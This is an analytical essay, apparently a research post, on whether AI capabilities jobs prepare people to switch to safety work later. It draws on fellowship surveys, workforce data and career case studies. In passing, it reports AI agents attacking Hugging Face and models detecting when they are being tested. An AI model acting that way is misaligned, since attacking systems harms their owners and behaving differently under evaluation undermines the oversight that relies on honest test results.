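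None of these surveys compares alumni with similar people who took capabilities jobs instead. MATS accepts about one applicant in twenty, and most of those it picks would probably have done well anywhere. So the surveys are good evidence that the direct route leads to safety work for those who get onto it, but weak evidence that it trains people better than a lab does. A few alumni thought their engineering skills would have improved more if they hadn't taken the direct route. A former machine-learning engineer told MATS that they would plausibly have progressed more as an engineer by staying in their old job, because the problems there were harder and closer to the foundations of the software. Another respondent said they would otherwise have spent more time improving at coding.

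### Too few people to supervise

The best reply to Rogero is that the alternatives are full. In the last quarter of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at labs, nonprofits, think tanks, government bodies and safety companies. The findings, published in 2026 as an update to a 2024 study by yams, Jones and colleagues based on 31 interviews, concluded that the field is short of senior researchers who can supervise junior ones. Each can mentor only a few people well, so even organisations with money to spend hire only people who need little help and can't take on the juniors who might have become the next supervisors.

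Kidd describes a similar job market. Employers tell him that they have money and a clear need for staff, but that applicants don't meet their standards. He also estimated that the AI safety field grows by about 25% a year, while applications to MATS grow by 40–70%. If applications grew by 50% a year, the number of applicants per job in the field would rise by about a fifth each year.

The study is limited because one person did all the interviews and wrote the report, and MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field. MATS describes the result as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. Employers explained why they don't hire people, but the study doesn't include the views of those they turned down. MATS also has an interest in the diagnosis, since its purpose is to train the people who are supposedly missing. It hasn't formally checked how the predictions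 in its 2024 study turned out. Supervision didn't limit growth everywhere, because some large organisations had the capacity to grow but couldn't get approval for more posts.

But other evidence suggests the bottleneck is real. Clay found that 11% of fellows did another fellowship after the one he was studying. He thought this was inefficient, although some people may need six months to change fields instead of three. One respondent to MATS's 2024 survey had been applying for years to every safety job that fitted their constraints.

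The second premise only helps people whom safety employers turn away but who can still get a capabilities job at a frontier lab. This can happen because the labs put far more effort into capabilities than into safety, as Rogero complains, so they have more capabilities openings. They also want some kinds of engineer that a small nonprofit has no use for. Nobody has counted how many people are in this position. Kidd's figures suggest that people who don't get a safety job often can't get a job at a lab either, since labs also reject nearly everyone.

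If someone is turned down for safety jobs but gets a lab offer, the lab job still has to be better than a doctorate or a job at an ordinary software company. MATS's interviewees wanted people who could navigate a large production codebase and judge whether AI-written code is good. Senior engineers do this much better than juniors, and according to the study they usually learn it through years in industry. Many companies that don't train frontier models have large codebases.

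Frontier labs have an advantage that others can't match in one kind of safety work. MATS distinguishes safety research from implementation, which means building safety measures into a product without making the model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. It found that nobody can study implementation outside a frontier lab, and that labs tend to fill these jobs with their own engineers, who already know the company's systems. For an engineer who wants such a job, a few years elsewhere in the same lab may be the best preparation. This is the clearest evidence for the second premise, but it is narrow. The skill is partly specific to the company, in Becker's sense, and an engineer could acquire it without a capabilities job, by working on the lab's security or internal tools.

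The study also shows that a capabilities job may not provide what safety employers rely on most, which is their own experience of working with a candidate or the word of a colleague they trust. They give this more weight than credentials, interviews or even publications. A fellowship is designed to produce such a reference, although some employers complained that three months is often too short to tell whether someone can work independently. Praise from a pretraining manager will count for much less unless safety researchers know the manager and share their standards.

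### For whom each side is right

Rogero is right about experienced machine-learning researchers. Someone who has led projects and published good work is the kind of person safety organisations say they can't find, and could start supervising juniors almost at once. Each year they spend on capabilities, the safety field loses a mentor as well as a researcher. They might learn more about large-scale training at a lab, but they already have plenty of career capital.

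He is probably right about promising early-stage researchers too, provided that a fellowship, a safety team or a good doctoral supervisor will take them. They need practice in choosing research questions more than in running large systems, and they need a safety researcher who can vouch for them. Someone with a lab offer who has never applied for anything in safety does not yet know what their alternative is. MATS estimated that its application takes one to two hours.

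The career-capital argument is stronger for software engineers with no research record, especially those who want to implement safety measures inside a lab. A fellowship of a few months won't make them senior engineers. If a frontier lab would give them demanding work and an ordinary company would not, they may well learn more at the lab, whichever team they join. But they should compare the lab with a real job offer from an ordinary company, and they should ask the lab about its safety teams first.

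The hardest cases are capable people whom safety employers have rejected several times but a lab wants to hire for capabilities work. The shortage of mentors really does limit their options, and the lab may be offering the best training they can get. Whether that justifies taking the job depends on how much harm the job does and how likely they are to leave it.

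## How often researchers move from capabilities to safety

A person considering a capabilities job needs to estimate *p*, the chance that they will switch to safety work in time for it to matter. They can look at how often other researchers have switched, but that rate can be defined in several ways, and most of the available data measures a version that doesn't help to estimate *p*.

### Three rates

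The *mover rate* is the share of capabilities staff who ever move to safety work. The *recruit share* is the share of people entering safety work who came from capabilities work. Among people who took a capabilities job planning to move to safety later, the *follow-through rate* is the share who did. Only the follow-through rate tests the career-capital argument, because the argument is meant for people with such a plan.

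Some invented numbers show how far apart the three can be. Suppose 300 people become safety researchers, and 30 of them come from frontier labs that employ 6,000 capabilities staff between them. The recruit share is 10% and the mover rate is 0.5%. The follow-through rate is unknown, because nobody has recorded how many of the 6,000 planned to switch. Now suppose that 20 of the 30 had planned the move when they joined their lab, and the other 10 only became worried about AI later. The follow-through rate could still be almost anything:

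| Invented case | Staff who joined planning to switch | Planners who switched | Follow-through rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few planners | 25 | 20 | 80% |
| Some planners | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Many planners | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |

The mover rate is the same in all three cases, and so is the recruit share, with one in ten new safety researchers coming from a lab. But the plan to start in capabilities and move to safety later works for most people in the first case and almost nobody in the last.

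The mover rate is a poor guide to *p* partly because most capabilities staff never planned to switch. *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (Hilton, 2022), a post by an employee at the time, reports the impression, without survey data, that only a minority of the company's employees would have named reducing existential risk from AI as their top reason for joining. Hilton adds that some employees came to care about that risk after they arrived. If one of them later moves to a safety team, the mover rate rises, but the move isn't evidence of how often people who plan to switch do so.

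Timing is another problem. Someone who joined last spring and planned to stay three years has neither kept nor broken that plan, and many people at frontier labs joined recently. In *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, Nolan (2026) reports estimates by Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks technical staff through public information. Zeki estimates that research and engineering staff are growing by about 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI. If those rates held over the past year, at least 60% of Anthropic's researchers and engineers, and about half of OpenAI's, have been there for less than twelve months. Counting everyone still at a lab as a failed switcher would therefore make the follow-through rate look much too low. A fair count would include only people whose planned leaving date has passed, or use survival analysis, as medical trials do when some patients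 are still alive at the end.

### The size of the safety field

In September 2025 one researcher tried to count everyone working on AI safety by listing the organisations, visiting their websites and estimating how many staff each had. The total was equivalent to about 1,100 full-time workers, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The same researcher's estimates for 2022 were 300 technical and 100 non-technical workers.

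The count of technical safety researchers shows where people work now, not where they worked before, so it gives only the denominator for the share of safety researchers who came from capabilities work. It can also be used to set a rough upper limit on the share of capabilities researchers who move to safety. Zeki tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering roles at ten companies in August 2026, including some safety researchers. The number of technical safety researchers grew by about 300 between 2022 and 2025. If all 300 had come from those ten companies, they would equal about 1.4% of that workforce.

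The true ceiling is higher, because newcomers also replaced people who left, the field has kept growing since, and the count missed many people. A member of one Berkeley research group said it had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 in the count, and several Chinese groups were left out. But even 1,000 arrivals from the ten companies would be less than 5% of their researchers and engineers. The labs are so much bigger than the safety field that the mover rate has to be low, even if everyone who planned to switch did so on schedule. Critics therefore cannot use a low mover rate to show that *p* is low.

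OpenAI shows how much these figures depend on definitions. Hilton put the number of alignment researchers there at about 30 in 2022, alongside about 100 people working on capabilities and 15 on policy. The 2025 count was 15 technical safety staff. In May 2026 Zico Kolter, an OpenAI board member, testified in the court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that about 200 people at the company work on safety, according to The Verge's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026). Kolter was including teams that build guardrails, run evaluations, carry out investigations and write the specification for how models should behave.

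If ten engineers moved from pretraining into these teams, they would make up two-thirds of a safety staff of 15 but a twentieth of a staff of 200. The definition of safety work also determines which moves count as a switch. An engineer who leaves product work to build misuse filters has moved to safety by Kolter's definition, but perhaps not by the narrower one. By 2022, OpenAI's chief scientist had begun spending half his time on safety, which could count as a full switch, half a switch or none, depending on the counting rule.

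### What safety researchers say about their own careers

The simplest way to measure the recruit share would be to ask safety researchers what they did before. The closest surveys, which the funder Coefficient Giving ran in 2020 and 2023, asked about something else. They covered people who were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by one of the funder's grantmakers, summarises the results. In 2023, the 329 respondents each listed the four most important influences on their careers. University groups came first, with 25%, followed by 80,000 Hours with 20% and effective altruism conferences with 12%.

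The published list of common answers, which includes items that only five people named, has several employers on it, such as Redwood Research, but no frontier lab. This is mild evidence that few people in the field regard a lab job as what set them on their path. It reveals little about where they worked, though, since an engineer could credit 80,000 Hours with the decision to spend three years at OpenAI before moving to safety. Coefficient Giving also warns that the sample may not be representative. It found some respondents through organisations that run career programmes, and respondents knew that the survey came from a funder of such programmes.

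The same post includes career histories of nine people doing work the grantmaker considers valuable. None of the histories includes a capabilities job at a frontier lab before the person started in safety. Several people went more or less directly from university to a fellowship or internship. But the grantmaker chose the nine to illustrate what groups, workshops and fellowships can achieve, so former lab engineers were unlikely to be included.

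About 125 alignment researchers answered questions about their demographics, personality traits and opinions about the field in the survey reported in Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*. One more question, about each researcher's last job, would be enough to measure the share who came from capabilities work. A second, about when they decided to move into safety, would distinguish planned switches from unplanned ones. The MATS alumni surveys follow people out of a safety fellowship, so they measure movement in the opposite direction.

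### Staying at a lab and moving between labs

Investors and recruiters have much better data on careers than the safety field does, but they collect it for their own purposes. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public profiles, looked at people the main labs had hired at least two years earlier. At Anthropic, 80% were still there at the end of their second year, compared with 78% at DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI.

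These figures limit how many people can have switched quickly by changing employer. At most a fifth of Anthropic's hires and a third of OpenAI's can have moved to a safety job elsewhere within two years. Those maximums assume, implausibly, that nobody left for any other reason, so they are only a loose guide to the mover rate. SignalFire also counted employees of every kind, including those already on safety teams. It relied on LinkedIn profiles, where dates are sometimes missing, and studied 2023 and 2024, before the labs' latest growth.

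A rougher calculation from Zeki's newer figures gives a similar result. Anthropic hired 22 researchers and engineers in 2025 for each one who left, and OpenAI hired 5.7. Combined with the growth rates above, those ratios imply that about 7% of Anthropic's technical staff left in a year and about 21% of OpenAI's. Both percentages are approximate, because the growth rates are averages since 2022 and the ratios are for 2025 alone. But they suggest that few technical staff leave for safety organisations, at least from Anthropic, because few leave for any reason.

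SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and that the ratio between DeepMind and Anthropic was nearly 11 to 1. Fortune (2025) reported this as a sign that Anthropic was winning the competition for talent. These moves don't necessarily show people switching to safety work, even if Anthropic is the most safety-minded lab, because an engineer who leaves OpenAI's pretraining team for Anthropic's is still doing capabilities work. The ratios also don't show how many people moved, since eight moves against one and 800 against 100 both come out at 8 to 1.

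Zeki traced where people went after leaving DeepMind in the year to August 2026. Anthropic took 25% of them, Meta 21% and OpenAI 14%. The other 40% went elsewhere, including to start-ups, so the share who joined an independent safety organisation was probably far smaller than 40%, though Nolan gives no figure. Zeki also sorts people by specialism, and found that 19.2% of those leaving DeepMind worked on language models and systems that handle several kinds of data, compared with 15.6% of those joining. The firm could probably identify safety researchers in the same way, which would give a usable estimate of how often people move from capabilities to safety when they change companies.

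Moves within a company may be the most common kind, but they are harder to detect because an engineer who transfers from pretraining to alignment at the same lab often keeps the same job title. One of Zeki's categories is "member of technical staff", a title that alignment researchers at OpenAI also hold.

People also transfer out of safety teams. OpenAI closed its mission alignment team in early 2026 and moved the team's seven employees to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Data that records only a person's employer would not show these moves. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2024) that the company had once had about 30 people working on the safety of AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most tasks) and that only about 16 remained. His figures are one person's estimate and do not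 show where the others went. These losses matter to the career-capital argument because *L*, the value of the later safety work, depends on how long the person keeps doing it. Someone who joins a safety team a few months before the company closes it has switched to safety but has had little time to contribute.

Hilton's post gives a more exact count for one team. OpenAI's main alignment team had seven members at the end of 2020, when a group of OpenAI staff left to found Anthropic. In August 2022, four of the seven still worked at OpenAI and none worked at Anthropic. Because all seven were already doing alignment work, the count is evidence about how long some alignment researchers stayed at one company, not about any of the three rates.

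Seven people are also too few to support a general conclusion. A team could plausibly lose three of its seven members if each had anywhere from about an 18% to a 90% chance of staying. Commenters also objected to Hilton's choice of group. They said that many OpenAI employees who cared about safety had engineering and other jobs outside that team, and that a large number of them left at around the same time. Counting those people instead would have given a very different impression. In March 2026 Hilton added a note warning that many of the post's claims were no longer true of OpenAI.

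### Authors who change subject

Published papers record what people work on and when, so they could in principle reveal both the mover rate and the recruit share. They do show that many people have taken up safety research recently. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counts 34 safety papers in 2020, or 0.5% of the papers accepted at the venues it covers, and 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. Growth accelerated between 2023 and 2024, when the count rose from 160 to 580.

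Most of the new papers seem to come from outside the field's own institutions. One tracker of safety papers could connect five of the nine it found for 2019 to a known safety organisation or funder, but only 150 of the 954 it had found for 2026. People who once worked on capabilities must have written some of the rest, and students wrote others as their first papers, but a count of papers does not show how many came from each group.

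*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) comes closer to what is needed, since it covers authors as well as papers. Its dataset has 6,442 papers by 20,690 people, and each author has a score from 0 (writes only about AI ethics) to 1 (writes only about safety). But the researchers first discarded every paper that matched none of their safety or ethics keywords, which would remove most capabilities papers. Someone with ten papers on scaling and one on interpretability could appear in the data as a pure safety researcher.

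*Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) studies a different question, but its method would work better. It labels each author in each year as a researcher in AI, computer systems or theory, according to where most of their papers fall, and records a migration whenever an author's label changes between one active year and the next. If the labels were capabilities and safety instead, the number of migrations to safety divided by the number of capabilities authors would give a yearly mover rate, and the same number divided by the number of new safety authors would give the recruit share. Migrants would have to be separated from beginners, though, because the study's measure of inflow combines people who have changed subject with people who are publishing for the first time.

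Even then, the method would miss many of the people the career-capital argument is about, because frontier labs publish little of their most valuable work. Nolan notes that DeepMind introduced tougher internal reviews and a six-month embargo for some sensitive papers on generative AI. An engineer who spent four years on scaling without publishing, and then wrote a safety paper, would look like a beginner, so both the mover rate and the recruit share would be too low.

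The study's designers would also have to decide how large a change of subject counts as a switch. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) uses Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure how much authors' topics changed from one period to the next in five areas of research. In its usual form, this measure is 0 when two mixtures of topics are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. The typical author scored between 0.25 and 0.30, which the paper treats as stable. If the paper uses the usual form, someone who had worked on a single topic and then wrote half their papers on a new one would score 0.31, just above that range. Many researchers may therefore change a good part of their work without anyone thinking they have left their field, and one safety paper is weak evidence that its author has switched.

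### The people who planned to switch and did not

Nobody has published a study that follows people who said, when they took a capabilities job, that they planned to move to safety work. So neither supporters nor critics of the career-capital argument can cite a figure for how many made the move.

Without data, people rely on stories, which come from a biased sample. People who made the switch now work in safety, where they mentor newcomers, speak at events and write about their careers. Few of those who meant to switch but never did have any reason to write about it, and they are scattered across labs, start-ups and other industries. Judging a plan only by the people for whom it worked is called survivorship bias.

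Suppose, to use invented numbers again, that 200 people join labs intending to switch to safety work, and 20 of them do. A student who finds those 20 at safety organisations and asks whether the plan worked will hear "yes" from all of them, although it failed for 90% of the people who tried it. To correct this error, the student needs to find the 180 who didn't switch.

Some of the 180 will have come to think AI is less dangerous, or decided that they could do more good where they were. Others will have tried to move and failed. In 2026, interviewers spoke to 18 experienced professionals who were trying to enter AI safety from fields such as technology, law and policy. One had been through an eight-stage, eight-month hiring process for a single role. An engineer who follows the plan and applies for safety jobs but gets none still has a *p* of zero.

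Asking people years later would only partly solve the problem, because memories change to fit what happened. An engineer with six years in pretraining may remember their plan to leave as a passing thought, and someone who moved to safety by chance may remember having intended it. Both errors would make the follow-through rate look higher than it is, so a study has to record people's plans before they start the job.

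The bias runs the other way inside a lab. An employee who asks colleagues about their plans will hear only from people who have not left, and at a fast-growing company most of them will have joined recently. The employee could easily conclude that people talk about moving to safety but never do it, when many of those who did have left the company.

A better study would not be expensive. Career advisers such as 80,000 Hours talk to people before they accept these jobs, and could ask whether they plan to switch and by what date. They could then check public profiles every year, as Christopher Clay did for former safety fellows, so the result would not depend on who answered a questionnaire. If 100 people had passed their planned date and 20 had switched, the estimate would be 20%, give or take about 8 percentage points, which is precise enough to tell whether the plan usually works or usually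 fails. People who seek career advice are probably more committed than those who don't, so the study would probably overstate the follow-through rate.

Labs could already answer part of this question, because their personnel records presumably show how many capabilities staff asked to move to a safety team last year and how many of them the lab let move. A person with an offer from a lab can ask for both numbers before accepting. The numbers would cover only people who asked, and only moves within that lab, but they would be closer to that person's own *p* than anything yet published.

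## What documented career moves show

Until a lab or a career adviser collects figures like these, the best evidence about the switch comes from the careers of particular people. Four questions help to sort them:

1. Did the person do capabilities work?
2. Did they say beforehand that they meant to switch?
3. Did they move to safety work, or to warning the public?
4. Which capital did they use afterwards: skill, credibility or access?

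A career supports the whole argument only if the answer to each of the first three questions is yes and the capital in the fourth would have been harder to gain on the direct route. For many famous departures, the answer to the second question is no, so they aren't evidence of how often people follow through.

| Person | Capabilities work? | Plan stated beforehand? | Next move | Capital used most |
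|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon | Yes, pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic | None in his own accounts | Public warning, 2026 | Credibility |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Yes, in a broad sense | No, he changed his mind | Public warning, 2023 | Credibility |
| Yoshua Bengio | Yes, in a broad sense, at a university | No, he changed his mind | Safety research and policy, 2023 | Credibility and skill |
| Ilya Sutskever | Yes, at OpenAI | Unclear | OpenAI's safety team, then his own company | Skill and credibility |
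| Dario Amodei | Yes, at OpenAI | Worried beforehand, plan unclear | Co-founded Anthropic, 2021 | All three |
| Jacob Hilton | Partly, at OpenAI | Unclear | Alignment Research Center, 2023 | Skill |
| Joe Benton | No | Does not apply | METR, 2026 | Skill and access |
| Josh Engels | No | Does not apply | METR, 2026 | Skill |

### Jacob Coxon

Coxon studied mathematics at Cambridge and joined OpenAI in July 2023. He did pretraining research there and, from 2026, at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026, aged 27, he resigned and explained why in a thread on X. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, accusing both of racing towards AI that improves itself. The thread had more than 115 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and the count later passed 160 million.

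Reports differ on how long Coxon spent at Anthropic. TechSpot reported that he joined in July 2026, but Coxon told Axios that he left after four months, two months short of the six that employees must work before any of their shares vest. His figures are consistent, so he probably started around May.

Coxon has explained his move to Anthropic more fully than his original decision to join OpenAI. In May 2023, weeks before he started at Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Sam Altman signed a statement saying that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so a new recruit could easily have known about the danger. *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic* (Booth, 2026) reports that when TIME asked Coxon whether he regretted his work, he answered "Definitely". But he added that the world had looked very different three years earlier, and that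 it takes time to absorb emotionally that there is a decent chance of everything going wrong. He seems to have heard the arguments early but not felt their force until later.

Coxon mentions no earlier plan to move into safety work in his thread, or in the interviews that TIME and Axios published. This is fairly good evidence that he had none. When a pretraining researcher warns about extinction, the obvious objection is that he helped create the danger. If Coxon had long planned to learn the trade and then leave, he could have said so in reply, but he expressed regret instead.

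By early 2026 he was choosing his employer partly on safety grounds. He told the Wall Street Journal, in an interview quoted by Common Dreams, that he joined Anthropic because it was known for its work on model safety. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) also reported that he considered it the more cautious company. So he was probably aware of the risks when he took his second job, though perhaps not his first. But he gave trust in the company as his reason and didn't mention skills he hoped to use elsewhere. 80,000 Hours still makes an exception on this ground to its advice against such jobs.

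His trust lasted about four months. He still thought Anthropic's efforts were genuine, but he had come to believe that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses humans without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but he expected that any company under pressure to race would start cutting corners.

He left because of two conclusions rather than any single discovery. He told Booth that AI progress was speeding up and that it was not under control. As evidence of the speed, he cited mathematics, where AI had recently solved several long-standing problems. He feared that similar progress in AI research would set off a feedback loop, with each generation of models speeding up work on the next. As evidence of the lack of control, he cited the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He also told Axios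 that models now routinely detect when they are being tested. Much of this evidence did not exist when he joined OpenAI, which is another reason to think he changed his mind.

### What Coxon did with his credibility

Coxon told TIME that he admired Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project and hoped to do similar work explaining to people what the world will look like, though he did not yet know what form it would take. *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown* (Grayson, 2026) reports that he spoke to about 200 people at Stanford University in November. He called for governments to limit the training of new models to 5% of AI computing power, and for an international agency to monitor chips and enforce the limit. He thought organising at the national level would achieve more than protesting at the companies.

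He had therefore moved to public warning, and his proposals are a start on policy work. He relied mainly on his credibility. Pretraining experience may help someone judge whether a 5% cap would work, but researchers outside the labs had been studying how to monitor AI chips for years. He used his access sparingly. The most striking inside information in his thread is that executives and senior researchers who speak carefully to the press express fear in private, and he could report this without revealing technical secrets.

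Support from people who had never left safety work also made his warning more credible. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly backed it and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, both safety researchers, supported it too. Outsiders had little reason to trust one departing employee's account of his colleagues' beliefs until those colleagues confirmed it.

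Coxon's thread drew a much larger response than the earlier resignations Lichtenberg (2026) compares it with in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI's superalignment team in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 drew about a million in 48 hours. Coxon's thread drew about 19 times as many views as Leike's post. Leike and Sharma had both worked on safety, so a supporter of the career-capital argument might conclude that the public listens more to people who built the dangerous technology.

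Lichtenberg credits the timing instead. Polls had turned against data centres in February and March 2026, and by September at least 71% of Americans opposed having one built near them. He adds that warnings can spread in a cascade, in which people come to believe a claim because they keep encountering it, so a large audience is not evidence that the claim is true.

His explanation is plausible but incomplete. Sharma resigned just as opinion was turning, and seven months of worsening polls seem to do little to explain a hundredfold difference in views. People who dislike data centres may also be thinking of their electricity bills. Coxon himself complained at Stanford that most of the public opposes AI for the wrong reasons, such as climate change. The attack on Hugging Face and July's open letter from lab employees came between the two resignations. The cases differ in so many ways that nobody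 can say how much Coxon's background in pretraining added.

A large audience is also not the same as influence. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a British MP proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that month to suspend AI development until the United States has a federal regulator, but Lichtenberg says he was already working on such legislation. Two months after resigning, Coxon told Grayson he felt he was "still shouting into the wind".

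Even if pretraining did make Coxon more credible, someone who plans the same career may not gain the same credibility. People tend to trust witnesses who speak against their own past and interests. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares, though he kept those he had earned at OpenAI, and he was criticising work he had chosen to do. Someone who joined a lab intending to leave and warn the public would look more like a campaigner collecting evidence. If the plan came out, critics could say this person's years inside had taught them nothing they did not already believe.

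Coxon told the Stanford audience that technically minded students had about a year to contribute at labs like OpenAI and Anthropic before self-improving AI takes over. After that, he said, "it's all politics for all of us". Grayson's summary is unclear on whether Coxon was recommending those jobs. But if his forecast is right, someone who starts at a lab in 2027 and plans to learn for three years will finish after the technical skills have lost most of their value. Credibility and contacts might still be useful in politics, though people can also build those in government or at a think tank. Coxon's forecast is more pessimistic than most, and 80,000 Hours' estimate of five years would leave more time.

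### Senior scientists who turned to safety

Geoffrey Hinton spent most of his career on neural network research that helped make modern AI possible. In May 2023 he left Google so that he could speak freely about AI's risks, and he became one of the best-known people warning about them. He had thought that general AI was decades away, but Lichtenberg recalls that by the time he left he was revising that estimate down. He cannot have planned this change from the start, because the belief that prompted it was new.

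Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, turned to safety in 2023, after ChatGPT persuaded him that human-level AI might be much closer than he had assumed. He then chaired an international scientific report on AI safety for governments, and in 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that tries to design safe AI systems. He brought technical skill as well as fame to this work. His group's earlier research included attention, a technique that lets a network weigh different parts of its input and that today's language models depend on.

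Bengio did that work at the University of Montreal. His career shows that a reputation for making AI more capable can be extremely useful to safety, but not that earning one requires a job at a frontier lab. It is also a poor model for a 25-year-old, since Bengio and Hinton had been leaders in their field for decades before they spoke out. Bengio has had the influence on machine learning that Expert 8 hoped risk-aware people could win, but he took some thirty years to build the reputation behind it.

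Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, was spending half his time on safety by 2022. In 2023 he began co-leading the superalignment team with Leike, and in May 2024 he resigned. He had moved from capabilities to safety within one company, and he had far more say over its direction than a junior engineer would. He then founded Safe Superintelligence, which aims to build a superintelligent system safely. Its work includes both capabilities and safety, so the third question has no simple answer for him.

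Amodei's worries about AI safety before he worked on frontier models are the best documented in this group. He co-wrote an influential paper on practical safety problems in 2016, while at Google, and then led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI. In 2021 he and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, saying they wanted to put safety first.

A supporter of the career-capital argument could count Amodei as a success, since he used what he learned at OpenAI to build a company that employs many safety researchers, including Hubinger. A critic could reply that Anthropic also trains some of the world's most powerful models, and that Coxon accuses it of taking part in the race. The argument describes someone who leaves capabilities work, but Amodei runs a company that does both capabilities and safety work. Counting career switches can therefore mislead, because a move to an organisation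 founded on safety concerns can involve more capabilities work than the previous job.

### Jacob Hilton's gradual move

Of the careers in the table, Jacob Hilton's comes closest to the one the argument describes. At OpenAI he worked on reinforcement learning and helped develop an algorithm that let AI agents learn from less experience. He later worked on making language models truthful, and on what goes wrong when developers train a model too hard on an imperfect measure of what people want. In 2023 he left for the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical work on alignment, and later became its leader.

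Hilton did some capabilities work and then moved to safety work, so the first and third questions have fairly clear answers. But by the time he left OpenAI, he had already spent years on research that most people would call safety work, so a study that tracked only employers would date his switch too late. His early algorithm work was also very different from training the largest models, so his career is better evidence about machine-learning research in general than about pretraining.

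Hilton drew mainly on his skills. Experience of running experiments on language models is useful to anyone who studies how they fail. But the centre's research is largely mathematical, and Hilton also has a doctorate in mathematics, so it is hard to tell how much he owes to OpenAI. He has since published a deep-learning curriculum for people who want to work on aligning language models. Resources like this make a lab job a little less necessary for people taking the direct route.

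It is unclear whether he planned the move. His 2022 post about OpenAI shows that he took existential risk seriously by then, but he wrote it after several years at the company. Only a record from before he joined could show whether he went there to prepare for safety work or became more interested in safety while he was there.

### From one safety job to another

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR. He had planned to explain his decision later, but Coxon's resignation prompted him to publish *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) sooner. He agreed with Coxon about the danger, and doubted that governments would find the will to restrain AI while nobody outside the companies could see what the most advanced systems were doing. He argued that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever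 knowing, and he wanted to show that independent checks are possible.

Josh Engels, an interpretability researcher, also left a frontier lab's safety team for METR in 2026. Neither man's move was a switch into safety work, because both were already doing it. Leike's move wasn't either, since he continued his alignment research at Anthropic after leaving OpenAI.

These moves are still useful evidence about the alternative to a capabilities job. Benton knows how a frontier lab makes decisions, and his former colleagues include some of the people METR will need to talk to. Supporters of the career-capital argument expect people to gain such knowledge and contacts from a capabilities job, but he gained them on a safety team. For someone who could get a job like his, these benefits increase *D*, the value of the direct route.

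A count of people who left frontier labs for safety organisations in 2026 would include both Benton and Engels, so treating it as the number of capabilities researchers who switched to safety would overstate that number. Lichtenberg's article contains a smaller error, describing Benton as an Anthropic researcher on 10 September, about two weeks after he had left.

### Planned departures and changes of mind

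Among the people here who moved from capabilities work to safety or public warning, the best-documented cases are those who changed their minds. Hinton and Bengio came to think that powerful AI was much closer than they had believed, and Coxon lost confidence first in OpenAI and then in any company's ability to manage the danger alone. Hilton and Sutskever may have planned their moves, but nothing they wrote at the time confirms this or rules it out. None of the eight is documented to have taken a capabilities job with a stated plan to leave for safety work and then done so.

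Public cases probably overrepresent changes of mind, so they should not be taken as evidence that planned switches are rare. A candidate who wants a pretraining job has good reason not to announce that they plan to leave in three years. Journalists also have little interest in an engineer who transfers to an alignment team as planned, whereas a researcher who resigns in alarm may reach millions of people. These effects probably outweigh survivorship bias, which makes planners who switched more visible than those who never left.

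Someone taking a capabilities job could easily make a useful record by publishing their reasons, as Carlsmith did when he joined Anthropic, and adding the date by which they intend to leave and the safety work they hope to do. If they did not want their employer to see it, they could give it to a friend instead.

People who have left can supply some of the missing history. In a 2026 letter to former colleagues at Anthropic, Shaya Zarkesh described noticing motivated reasoning, the habit of finding arguments for what one already wants to believe, only after leaving. If that is common, what people say about their plans while they still work at a lab may be unreliable, and what they say after leaving may be more honest. But someone who has just given up a well-paid job also wants to believe that leaving was right, and may remember having doubts earlier than they did.

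Coxon, a pretraining researcher, left four months into a job at a new company because he reached a new conclusion about the danger of AI. Someone who takes a capabilities job for career capital and plans to switch later may have reached much the same conclusion before accepting the job, so further evidence that AI is dangerous may not push them to leave. They need a trigger that doesn't depend on a change in their beliefs, such as a fixed date, a specific safety job or an agreed sign that the lab can no longer be trusted.

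## Pay, equity and contracts that make leaving costly

Setting an exit date in advance helps only if the person can afford to leave then. Frontier labs can make leaving on any date expensive through what are usually called golden handcuffs, pay arranged so that employees lose a lot of money if they leave early.

Salary is the weakest deterrent to leaving. Losing it matters most to people who have come to depend on it, for instance by taking on a mortgage that a nonprofit salary wouldn't cover.

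Share grants give employees a stronger reason to stay. A lab typically promises a new engineer shares, or options to buy shares at a fixed price, that vest (become the engineer's own) in stages, usually over four years. Many companies start with a cliff, a period in which nothing vests. In the usual version, described in Walker (2025), *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, a new hire waits a year for the first 25% of the grant and then receives the rest in monthly or quarterly instalments. Someone who leaves normally keeps what has vested and loses the remainder. Companies often add refresher grants each year, each with its own multi-year schedule, so an employee who stays nearly always has unvested equity to lose.

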